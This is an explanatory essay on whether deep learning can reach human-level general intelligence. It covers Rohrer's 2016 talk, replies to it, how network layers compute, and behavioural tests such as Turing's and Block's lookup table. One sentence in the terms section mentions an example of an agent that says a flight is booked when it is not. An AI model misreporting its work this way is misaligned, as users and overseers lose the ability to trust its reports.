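# Deep learning and human-level general intelligence: the gap that can be observed from outside

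## What did the argument say?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs made of many layers of simple calculating units learn from examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the wide range of things people can do. Researchers have long disagreed about whether deep learning can lead to AGI. The roboticist Brandon Rohrer took the sceptical side in a short conference talk in July 2016, *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*. He looked at what networks can do rather than how they work inside, and argued that people can do four things that networks cannot: switch context, make plans, generalise in perception, and adapt.

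### The workshop

Rohrer spoke at AGI-16, the ninth in a series of conferences on general intelligence, held in New York from 16 to 19 July 2016. The series began in 2008 because most AI research had split into narrow applications and few people still worked on the field's original aim, according to the preface to the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel, 2016). Rohrer shared one of the meeting's two workshops, "Can Deep Neural Networks Solve the Problems of Artificial General Intelligence?", with Leslie Smith of the University of Stirling, Cosmo Harrigan, and Pei Wang of Temple University. The timetable of a sister conference, BICA 2016's *Program for Sunday, July 17th* (2016), lists the workshop for two hours that morning, after a keynote by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning.

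According to *Brandon Rohrer PhD '02, SM '99*, a biography from the alumni club MITCNC, Rohrer had studied robotics and human rehabilitation at MIT, then worked on machine vision and machine learning at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. By 2016, he was at Microsoft, after a period at the seed company DuPont Pioneer.

The written version of the talk is a rough transcript with several mishearings. Deep Q-networks became "deep queue networks", Gary Marcus became "Gary Martins", and "conference" seems to have become "concert". Harrigan's talk is also recorded as a rough transcript. The exact wording is therefore not very reliable, and Rohrer's own writings are a better guide where a passage is garbled.

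### Some terms

A deep network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, which sets how much that input counts, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule to the total before passing it on. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton trace the idea to the observation that human intelligence emerges from networks of fairly simple neurons, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections.

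Training sets the weights. Rohrer explains how in a tutorial at e2eml.school, which KDnuggets also published, a month after the talk, as *How Convolutional Neural Networks Work* (2016). His example is a network that has to tell pictures of an X from pictures of an O, starting with random weights. Someone has already labelled each training picture with the right answer, so the program can measure the network's error and adjust the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces it. After many pictures, the weights reflect the patterns that recur rather than the quirks of single images.

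In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. The program picks an action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Training favours behaviour that brings the most reward over time, and later rewards usually count for less. Tom Everitt and three co-authors, in the first paper of the proceedings edited by Steunebrink and colleagues, multiply the value at step *t* by γ^(*t*−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 50 is worth about 0.006 at the start. A program that acts more or less at random may also never complete the series of actions that leads to a late reward.

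A language model is a deep network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act; the AI company Anthropic also calls it a scaffold. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books flights. The outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database, since the agent may say the flight is booked when it isn't.

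### The argument and its examples

Rohrer told his audience that the session's purpose was an inflammatory conversation, which may account for the title. The argument under it is more measured:

1. Deep learning finds patterns in data, in the form of weighted combinations of inputs. That is enough to get from raw pixels and sound to categories, numerical estimates, groupings and choices of action.
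2. The test of general intelligence is what an observer can see a system do. Its internal representations and processes do not enter into it.
3. The threshold is human performance. Can deep learning do everything that a person can?
4. People do four things that deep networks do badly. They switch context, make plans, generalise and adapt.
5. So there is a gap between deep learning and AGI. What ought to fill it, Rohrer left to his listeners.

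Rohrer was generous about what networks could already do. Many other talks at the conference had started from symbols, which leaves open how a machine gets symbols from camera and microphone readings. He thought deep learning was a plausible way to do this. A network shown raw pictures of cars learns features that look like cars, and one that works from audio recordings can place Beyoncé near Taylor Swift. He also mentioned a robot that learned about objects from YouTube videos and, with some other machinery, applied this to cooking.

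Rohrer had argued before the talk that only performance should count. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, a paper from his years at Sandia, he called for tests that favour no method, neural or symbolic, and reward each system "purely on its demonstrated merits". He suggested that if a machine reached human level on a broad enough measure, it arguably would not matter whether it worked like a brain. He took the subject further in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (Rohrer, 2010), a journal article on choosing a benchmark for interaction with the natural world. Philosophers have disputed whether behaviour can establish human-level intelligence, but Rohrer assumed in the talk that it can.

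Rohrer's example of context switching was a self-driving car. He held that existing systems map one set of inputs to one action, which people do not appear to rely on. A car trained in the United States would probably need more than a five-minute lesson to drive in the United Kingdom. The implied comparison is with a human driver, who adjusts to the other side of the road fairly quickly. The example is a little muddled, because the car has never driven on the left and has to learn how, which is closer to adaptation. Context switching in the strict sense would involve a car that had trained in both countries and only had to recognize which one it was in.

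Rohrer discussed planning through the example of deep Q-networks playing Atari video games. These networks are trained by reinforcement learning to estimate, from the current screen, how much long-term reward each possible move will bring. They played far better than people when the screen alone was enough to pick the right move, but he said they were awful at games that required a series of actions. He knew of ways around this, but no general way that used only deep networks. Programs were also having some success at chess and Go at the time, but Rohrer attributed the planning in those games to tree search rather than to the networks. In tree search, a program tries out possible moves and replies in advance and compares where they lead.

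Rohrer's account of generalisation starts with convolutional networks, the standard design for images in 2016. These slide the same small pattern detector across the whole picture, so a network that can find a cat in one corner can find it in any other. In his view, they do not recognise when things with different raw pixels are alike in some other way, as an office chair and a beanbag are. He added that the method needs data with a spatial layout. A robot with cameras, range sensors and microphones cannot arrange all its readings in a grid where neighbouring entries are related and distant ones are not.

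The transcript is hard to follow at this point, but the tutorial at e2eml.school has a clear version of the argument. Convolutional networks are the wrong tool if the data are just as useful after someone swaps the columns around, as with a table of customers' names, addresses and purchases. The same tutorial also describes fully connected layers, which take their input as a plain list and ignore which values are next to each other. The complaint about grids is therefore an objection to convolution, and it doesn't settle what other deep networks can do with a robot's sensors.

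Rohrer agreed most warmly with what Marcus's keynote said about adaptation. He wanted benchmarks in which a system learns a set of tasks and then faces a completely new one, or in which the world changes fundamentally during the task. He also proposed a match in which a computer and a person each play ten games of chess and then play each other. This rule would remove the advantage a program gains from practising on millions of games, so the match would compare how much each player learns from a little experience.

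Of these four points, only the one about Atari games is supported by measured results. The point about the car is a guess, the chess match is a proposed experiment, and the point about perception is inferred from how convolution works. That is reasonable for a short talk meant to start an argument, but as Rohrer presented them in 2016, three of the four shortfalls were closer to predictions than findings.

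### Replies at the same workshop

In *Deep neural networks*, a position paper subtitled "the only show in town?", Smith (2016) deliberately argued in favor of deep neural networks because the other speakers' abstracts all argued against them. He began by noting that most people in 2016 used the term to mean feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output and each input is processed independently. Smith did not think such networks would solve the problems of AGI, though he thought they could be useful components.

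But the phrase isn't limited to them. Engineers can add recurrence, or connections that loop back so earlier inputs affect later outputs. They can use units that send timed pulses, as nerve cells do, units closer in complexity to real neurons, or chemical-like signals that alter many connections at once. They can make the network wide as well as deep, as the cerebellum seems to be. In Smith's view, all of these would still be deep neural networks, and human brains are too.

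If a brain counts as a deep network, then by definition some deep network has general intelligence. That doesn't help an engineer who cannot build a brain, and Smith left open which of the brain's features matter. He and Rohrer hardly differ about the feedforward networks then in common use. The stronger part of Smith's reply is about recurrent networks, which researchers had been training for years. These networks retain information from earlier inputs, so they can respond to the same input in different ways. Rohrer's description of one set of inputs mapped to one action does not fit them.

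In *Deep learning for AGI*, Harrigan (2016) surveyed about two years of recent research, much of it relevant to Rohrer's list. For delayed rewards, he described a system that works at several time scales and sets itself intermediate goals. It did very well on a game that had been hard for the original deep Q-network. Another design gives the network the goal along with the situation, so it can choose a different action in the same situation when the goal changes. For memory, he described the neural Turing machine, a network that can write to and read from a separate store and had learned simple tasks such as sorting.

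Harrigan also covered one-shot learning, learning a new category from a single example. People do this easily, but early deep reinforcement learning systems needed enormous amounts of data. Networks with an added memory had begun to do better. A related system, which learned to represent and execute small programs, reached perfect accuracy after eight training examples, while a more conventional network needed many more.

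Researchers were already working on each kind of weakness that Rohrer named, with some success. But these successes came from separate systems, each limited to a small family of tasks, and Rohrer was asking for everything a person can do. Harrigan himself did not expect the networks of 2016 to do all that on their own. He predicted hybrid systems, with deep learning as one component, and future networks that would look very different from those of the time.

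Pei Wang made a different objection. In a paper with Xiang Li, in the volume that Steunebrink and colleagues edited, he described mainstream machine learning as function approximation, in which a training program turns examples into a mapping from inputs to outputs and the system applies that mapping from then on. Wang's own program, NARS, is a reasoning system with no separate training period. It holds beliefs and revises them as evidence comes in. A belief supported by an amount of evidence *w* has a confidence of *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, so one example is enough for a tentative belief and further examples bring the confidence closer to 1. Because the beliefs keep changing, the answer to a question depends on the system's history and the context.

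This sounds much like Rohrer's complaint about one input and one action, but Wang and Li base their point on how the two kinds of system work inside. They compare the designs by argument, without testing them on common tasks. Under Rohrer's rule, the difference would count only once it showed up in performance.

### Two claims in one talk

The title of the talk is about what deep networks can ever do, but the body is about deep networks as they were in July 2016. Rohrer spoke of "existing approaches" and of what networks do "right now". The five steps support the claim about 2016. To support the claim in the title, they would need the further premise that no larger network, different training or new design that could still be called a deep network would do the four things well. Rohrer did not argue for that premise. He came closest when he said that he knew of no general solution to planning,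 which describes the state of the art at the time.

AI Impacts lists published arguments of this kind in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* and notes two ways to resist them. One can deny that human-level AI needs the ability in question, or deny that current methods cannot supply it. Rohrer's threshold leaves little room for the first reply. If human-level AI must do everything a person can, a machine that cannot cope with a changed world falls short by definition. The remaining question is whether networks can acquire the four abilities, which researchers can test again with each new system.

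Rohrer's own Sandia paper gives a reason to be wary of the larger claim. In it, he complained that researchers without a shared benchmark end up speculating about the ultimate limits of their own and other people's tools, and that they naturally underestimate the tools they know least. The complaint about speculation applies to his title, though the one about underestimating unfamiliar tools may not apply to him, since he knew deep learning well enough to teach it.

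The word "only" also causes a difficulty. Rohrer declined to count chess and Go because tree search did the planning, but his own rule forbids looking inside the system. Under that rule, a program that plans well should count, whichever part does the planning. Behaviour can show whether a whole system meets the human threshold, but whether deep networks alone would be enough is a question about parts. Answering it requires removing the search program, or the harness, and testing what the network can still do.

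## Is a deep network only a weighted combination of its inputs?

Rohrer started from the premise that deep learning finds patterns, "specifically in terms of weighted combinations of inputs". If a network could only add up its inputs with fixed weights, there would be many things it provably could never do. But this summary leaves out a small step that follows each addition and makes a large difference.

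### What a layer computes

The formula for one layer is *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The input *x* is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the outputs of the previous layer. *W* is a grid of weights with one row for each unit, so multiplying *W* by *x* gives each unit its own weighted sum of the inputs. The list *b* holds a bias for each unit, which shifts that unit's sum up or down. Training determines both *W* and *b*. The activation function *f* then changes each sum separately, and the results form the output *y*. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook on deep learning, recommends max(0, *z*) as the default choice of *f*. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

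A unit might take two neighbouring pixels as inputs, with a weight of 1 for the left pixel, −1 for the right, and a bias of −0.1. Brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2 give a sum of 0.6, which the unit passes on. Swapping the values gives −0.8, and equal brightnesses give −0.1. The unit outputs 0 in both cases. It therefore detects one kind of edge, because it responds only where the left pixel is more than 0.1 brighter than the right.

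### The "exclusive or" problem

The standard example of why *f* matters is "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No single weighted sum can compute "exclusive or". With weights *w*1 and *w*2 and bias *b*, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to *w*1 + *w*2 + 2*b*, and so do the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But for "exclusive or", the first total must be 0 and the second must be 2. Adding a cut-off doesn't help, since two numbers below the cut-off cannot have the same total as two numbers above it. When Goodfellow and colleagues fit a weighted sum to the four cases as closely as possible, both weights come out at 0 and the output is always 0.5.

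Two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output, are enough to solve it:

- *h*1 = max(0, *x*1 + *x*2)
- *h*2 = max(0, *x*1 + *x*2 − 1)
- *y* = *h*1 − 2*h*2

| *x*1 | *x*2 | *h*1 | *h*2 | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the max step, the same weights give *y* = 2 − *x*1 − *x*2, which is wrong for (0, 0). Any network without a non-linear step reduces to a weighted sum in this way, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A hundred such layers can therefore compute no more than one layer can.

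Rohrer's phrase is partly true. Chiang's lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) include a theorem that the functions computed by networks built with max(0, *z*) are exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many flat pieces. Within each piece, the network is a weighted combination of its inputs plus a constant. In the example, *y* equals *x*1 + *x*2 when that sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − *x*1 − *x*2 when it is above 1. The hidden units let the network use different weights in different regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

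### From pixels to parts

Stacking layers also changes the inputs to the later sums. The edge detector above takes pixels, but a unit in the next layer takes the outputs of many edge detectors and can respond to a particular arrangement of edges, such as a corner. Units in later layers can combine corners and curves into parts of objects, and parts into objects. Engineers do not specify what these units detect. As Goodfellow and colleagues explain, the training examples specify only what the final layer should produce, and the training procedure determines how to use the layers in between.

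One early experiment trained a deep network on a large set of face pictures. The first layer learned edges, the second learned eyes and noses, and the third learned larger portions of faces, according to *Microstructure Representation and Reconstruction of Heterogeneous Materials via Deep Belief Network* (2016), a materials science paper that uses the same technique. A network of this type can learn such features without labelled pictures.

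The progression is less regular in networks trained to classify photographs. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) compared what individual units respond to with the parts that people name, such as a wheel or a leg. The match was poor in the first two layers and better in higher layers in every network except one, which had learned to classify whole scenes rather than objects. Training a network to locate objects as well as label the picture strengthened the effect.

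Depth seems to help for reasons other than size. Goodfellow and colleagues report that accuracy at reading house numbers from photographs rose steadily as the network went from three layers to eleven. Making a three-layer network bigger without adding layers improved accuracy much less. The shallow networks began to overfit at around 20 million weights, doing better on the training pictures than on new ones, while the deep ones still benefited from having more than 60 million.

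### Existence and learning

The universal approximation theorem seems to remove any limit on what a network can represent. For any continuous function whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, however small, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output stays within that margin of the function for every such input. Kurt Hornik and colleagues, and separately George Cybenko, proved versions of this in 1989.

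The theorem does not give the size of the required network, which may be impossibly large. There are 2^(2^*n*) different yes-or-no functions of *n* binary inputs, so specifying one takes 2^*n* bits, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. The theorem also covers only a bounded range of inputs, and it shows that good weights exist, not that training will find them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that training may never reach the right weights, or may settle on a function that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere.

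A network can learn a function that fits its training examples but fails on other inputs. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Gary Marcus (2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers for training. The networks correctly copied the training numbers and some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a typical network produced 14. Adding more units or layers did not help.

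The network turned 1111 into 1110 because it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The last input was therefore 0 in every example. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the last input kept their random starting values. The correct last output was also always 0, and the network learned to produce 0 there whatever the input.

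Weights that copy every number exist, and anyone could write them down by hand. But "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it with 0" give the same answer for every even number. People given the task choose the first rule because they already expect some kinds of rule more than others. Nothing in the design of Marcus's networks favored that rule. A design that used the same weights for every digit would have favored it, and would have got the odd numbers right. Marcus makes a similar point about convolution, which builds in an assumption of this kind for pictures.

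### Attention

Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced in 2017, the year after Rohrer's talk. Its central operation, attention, also produces a weighted combination, but the model computes these weights from each input rather than keeping them fixed after training.

For every item in the input, such as a word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one item, it multiplies that item's query entry by entry with each item's key and adds up the products, which gives each item a score. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get positive weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each item's value by its weight and adds up the results.

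Suppose there are two items. The first has key (1, 0) and value 10, and the second has key (0, 1) and value 20. A query of (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and 0. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or about 0.88 and 0.12. The output is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20, which is about 11.2. Now change the query to (0, 2) and leave everything else alone. The scores become 0 and 2, the weights reverse, and the output is about 18.8. (Full-size models also scale the scores down before this step, which the example ignores.)

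In attention, the same two items contribute in different proportions depending on the query, which itself comes from the input. Training fixes the weights that produce queries, keys and values, but the mixing proportions depend on the input text. "Weighted combination of inputs" is accurate for a single attention step once the mixing weights are known, but it is misleading as a description of the model because it suggests that the proportions stay the same.

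### Feeding the output back in

In a single run, a network applies each layer once, so it does the same amount of computation however hard the question is. If its output goes back in as input, it can run more times for harder questions.

In a simple example, the output of the "exclusive or" network feeds back into one of its two inputs, while the other input receives a string of binary digits, one at a time. If the output starts at 0, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 produces 1, 1, 0, 1. The last output is 1 exactly when the string contains an odd number of 1s. The same few weights work for a string of any length, whereas a network without the loop would need more inputs for every extra digit.

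In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can, in principle, carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, meaning anything an ordinary computer program could do with unlimited memory. Their proof assumes unlimited running time and units that store numbers with unlimited precision. Real hardware rounds numbers off, so a real recurrent network of fixed size has a fixed amount of memory.

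Language models avoid part of this restriction by writing. A model produces one word or piece of a word, a simple program adds it to the text, and the model processes the longer text to produce the next piece. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text serves as working memory and can grow as the problem requires.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what writing intermediate steps adds in theory, for transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. If such a transformer has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems that split into many small calculations done side by side. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably not one of these problems, because under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for series of every length. A slightly generalised transformer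 can track the cups if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, noting the new arrangement after each swap. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of problems that are practical to compute.

These results also concern which weights exist, so they do not show that training will produce a model that reasons well. But anyone who argues that the kind of calculation deep networks perform prevents them from planning or reasoning has to explain why the loop should be ignored.

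### Three arguments from mechanism to limits

The best-known argument of this type is by François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library. His *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) compares a trained network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper. The inputs are points in a space with many dimensions, each layer moves the points a little, and by the last layer the points that belong together are easy to separate. Training works by small adjustments, so the whole movement has to be smooth. Chollet concluded that a network can learn a task only if a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs exists and the training examples cover the space densely. In his view, most computer programs cannot be learned this way, because the network needed would be impractically large or training would not find it.

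From this he predicted that deep networks could not learn to program, plan over the long term or apply the scientific method, however much data anyone supplied. Even with millions of product descriptions paired with the finished source code, he wrote, nobody could train a network to read a description and produce the code.

The prediction about programming was wrong, since language models now write working software from descriptions in plain English. The weak point in the argument is the inference that a smooth network can't follow exact rules. The "exclusive or" network is continuous, yet it gives exactly the right answer in all four cases. A network only has to be right at the inputs that occur, so its behavior between them may not matter.

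The 2025 edition of Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* accepts that a smooth function can, to an extent, contain discrete programs, much as a curve with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. It keeps the geometric view but puts more emphasis on a different objection, that the weights are frozen after training. Chollet therefore describes a model as a static database, from which a prompt retrieves and blends programs that the model memorised in training.

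His main example is addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums like 4357 + 8936 becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes. He puts the accuracy of language models that cannot run code at about 70%. He argues that these models estimate from similar sums and have not learned the method taught in school.

That may well describe a model that has to produce the whole answer at once. But a model that adds column by column, as taught in school, only needs to add two digits and a carry at each step and keep its place. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases for a column, and a small network can get all of them exactly right. For 4357 + 8936, the model would write 3 and carry 1, write 9, write 2 and carry 1, and finish with 13, giving 13293.

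Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that each have their own rule. He reports that between 2019 and 2025, language models grew by a factor of about 50,000, but their scores on it rose only from 0 to around 10%. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing. Chollet considered this the first sign of real fluid intelligence in an AI model, though he objected to the cost, which was more than $20,000 per puzzle for the higher score. He classes o3's method as "test-time adaptation", work that a system does on a problem while it is being tested, which he considers a departure from classic deep learning.

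OpenAI has described o3 as a language model trained to reason in text, so its layers presumably perform the same sort of calculation as those of its predecessors. If so, "a curve fitted to data" describes the models that scored 10% and the one that scored 88% equally well, and it cannot explain why the earlier models scored lower.

Marcus's argument depends less on geometry. He grants that with infinite data, deep networks could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, and there might be little need for other techniques. But data are always finite, so a network has to generalise. Marcus argues that networks can interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. The even-number experiment is his simplest evidence. He also cites Robin Jia and Percy Liang's tests of sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. Adding one irrelevant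 but similar-sounding sentence to the passage cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

Marcus lists ten concerns, and nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". He also writes that none of the problems come from flawed mathematics. So the paper is mainly a report on the systems of 2017, and several of its examples have dated. Marcus held, for instance, that deep learning could not learn a new idea from a verbal definition, such as a "schmister", a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. A current language model can use the word correctly as soon as it has the definition. He concludes that deep learning needs other techniques to reach general intelligence, but that is a stronger claim than problems observed "thus far" can support, just as Rohrer claims more in his title than in his talk.

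Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, contrasts functions with models. He imagines a device in which blowing air into a balloon lifts a lever. With enough measurements, a program can learn a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But this function contains nothing about how the device works, so it cannot predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon. He takes a second example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a driver can reach a destination by following a list of left and right turns but needs a map if the road is blocked.

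The map example is harder to answer. Anyone could add pinching to the measurements, but blocked roads come in combinations. If each of 30 roads can be open or closed, there are more than a billion cases, too many to list directions for each. But Darwiche also says that a function can capture any behaviour, intelligent or not. He doubts whether the function would be small enough to store and simple enough to learn from data. Finding a route is a function from the map, the closures and the destination to a series of turns. It is compact because it calculates the route instead of looking it up, and a network with a loop can do this kind of calculation. Darwiche's contrast is really between looking up an answer and working it out, and the formula for a layer doesn't determine which of these a trained network will do.

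### Walls and hurdles

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun reply to Marcus that critics have repeatedly said neural networks had hit a wall, and that each earlier obstacle could be overcome. In the 1960s the obstacle was non-linear functions, such as "exclusive or". Backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributes to the error, dealt with that in the 1980s. Later critics pointed to the difficulty of training, then the shortage of data and computing power, then the need for people to label the data. When Browning and LeCun wrote, the supposed obstacle was reasoning with symbols, as in algebra.

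They trace the disagreement to what each side means by symbolic reasoning. Marcus thinks a system can't reason with symbols unless it has built-in machinery for handling them, so he takes every mistake as evidence that the machinery is missing. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton think a system can learn to use symbols, and they look for the right behaviour rather than for symbols inside the machine. On this view, the ability comes in degrees, and a mistake shows only that the system has more to learn. In their example, the image generator DALL-E was asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, and it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel.

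This history is a good reason to distrust the next claim that deep learning has hit a wall, but it can't show that no wall exists. The critics were also partly right. The limit on single-layer networks was real, and its proof still holds. Researchers got past it by adding layers and finding a way to train them, and they got past later obstacles with new hardware, much larger datasets and training that needed no labels. Browning and LeCun themselves deny that scaling up alone will produce human-like intelligence. A critic who said in 2016 that the networks of the day needed something more could have been right, even while misjudging what deep learning would become.

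### Where a limit comes from

The description "it only combines its inputs" implies a strict limit for a single layer with fixed weights, but no similar limit for a network with several layers and a non-linear step between them, let alone for one that can write and then read what it wrote. These networks are still limited in how many steps they can take before answering and how much they can store. Those limits matter in practice, but they apply in some form to any physical machine, and to people.

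A trained network may fail at a task because of its design, its data or its training method. If someone can write down weights that do the task, the design is not the obstacle. Such weights exist for Marcus's copying networks, which failed on odd numbers because their training examples fitted two different rules. In other cases the data are sufficient and good weights exist, but training doesn't find them. Chollet's transformer that almost learns to add is probably one of these, since there are weights that add four-digit numbers exactly and he supplied plenty of examples. Goodfellow and colleagues note that there is no general guarantee that training a deep network will reach the best weights.

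Rohrer's self-driving car example can be classified in the same way. A car trained only on American roads has no examples of driving on the left, just as Marcus's networks had no examples of a number ending in 1. If the car failed in the United Kingdom, an engineer would have to rule out its training data as the cause before blaming the design.

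## Should general intelligence be judged by behaviour alone?

The second step of Rohrer's argument is that a machine has general intelligence if an observer can see it do everything a person does, whatever happens inside its network. This could be a definition of intelligence as nothing more than the capacity to behave in certain ways. It could also be a rule about evidence, that behaviour is the best sign of intelligence anyone has, though it might mislead. Rohrer did not say which he meant. The difference matters because the most famous objections are far stronger against the definition than against the rule about evidence.

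### Turing's game and Nilsson's jobs

Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man.

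Turing's test is typed so that a machine's looks and voice don't affect the result. He treated passing as enough to show intelligence, but he accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check other people's feelings either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks.

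Alan Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of his imitation game. In a version that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, each judge chatted with a person and a language model for five minutes. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they identified the machine in only 27% of cases. The model had been told to play a particular kind of person, and it did much worse without that instruction. Passing for human in a short chat is a real ability, but it doesn't show that a machine can do everything a person can.

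In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Today's tests of AI agents on paid freelance projects are similar. Nilsson argued for systems that start with some built-in abilities and learn the rest, much as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for every job.

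### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter removed people from the test altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent. An environment can be anything a computer could simulate that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over every such environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the score is between 0 and 1.

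Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.125, while an agent that earns half the reward in the simplest and the full reward in the other two scores about 0.095. The specialist scores higher because half the weight of the simplest environment is more than the other two weights combined. Legg and Hutter intended this preference for simplicity, as a version of Ockham's razor, but it is also a choice about which abilities matter.

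Nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute *K* in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings of digits in order and prints the first whose complexity is over a million bits. The second program would be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would produce a string that, by definition, no program under a million bits can produce. Researchers therefore have to use approximations.

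Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, stresses the further problem that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for some peculiar environment, that environment has a weight of one half. With a suitable choice of language, any agent can be rated optimal. The formula's results therefore depend on a human choice of language, even though the formula looks free of human prejudice.

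The formula scores an agent only on the rewards it earns, which is the important feature for Rohrer's purposes. So two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one reasons and the other looks up its actions in a list.

### The machine with every answer in a table

The philosopher Ned Block described such a list for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits within a set length, say an hour. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints its fourth. It repeats this until the time runs out.

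Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a fixed length. It replies by finding a stored conversation that matches the one so far and copying the next line. The machine would pass a conversation test of that length as well as a person would, but Block considered it no more intelligent than a toaster. He attributed any intelligence the judge detects to the programmers, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

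A table like this would be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 100-word exchange, which takes less than a minute to read aloud, can go in 10,000^100 ways, or 10^400. The visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even if the programmers left out nonsense and only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 exchanges. They could instead store a single reply to everything the judge might type, but if the judge typed half of the words, that would still leave 10^200 cases.

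Block anticipated the reply that nobody could ever build his lookup-table machine. He was attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If intelligence were simply a capacity for sensible conversation, the machine would have it, however big its table was. His argument seems right as an objection to the definition.

But the table's size matters if behaviour is evidence. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far too few to list replies for 10^400 exchanges. If it replies sensibly to nearly anything a judge types, it must be working out most of its replies rather than looking them up. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, made this argument precise in 2007. Physics limits how much any machine can store, so a fairly short conversation with unpredictable questions is enough to rule out a table. The judge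 can infer only that the machine has some compact way of producing good answers to questions nobody wrote down in advance, not that it thinks as people do.

Block's full table could handle an unforeseen task, contrary to another common reply. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules and asks for a good move. If the explanation fits within the time limit, it is part of one of the possible conversations, and the table already contains a good move. For questions about this morning's news, the table can contain the answer a person shut in a room would give, "I don't know." The table would fail only if the conversation ran longer than the limit.

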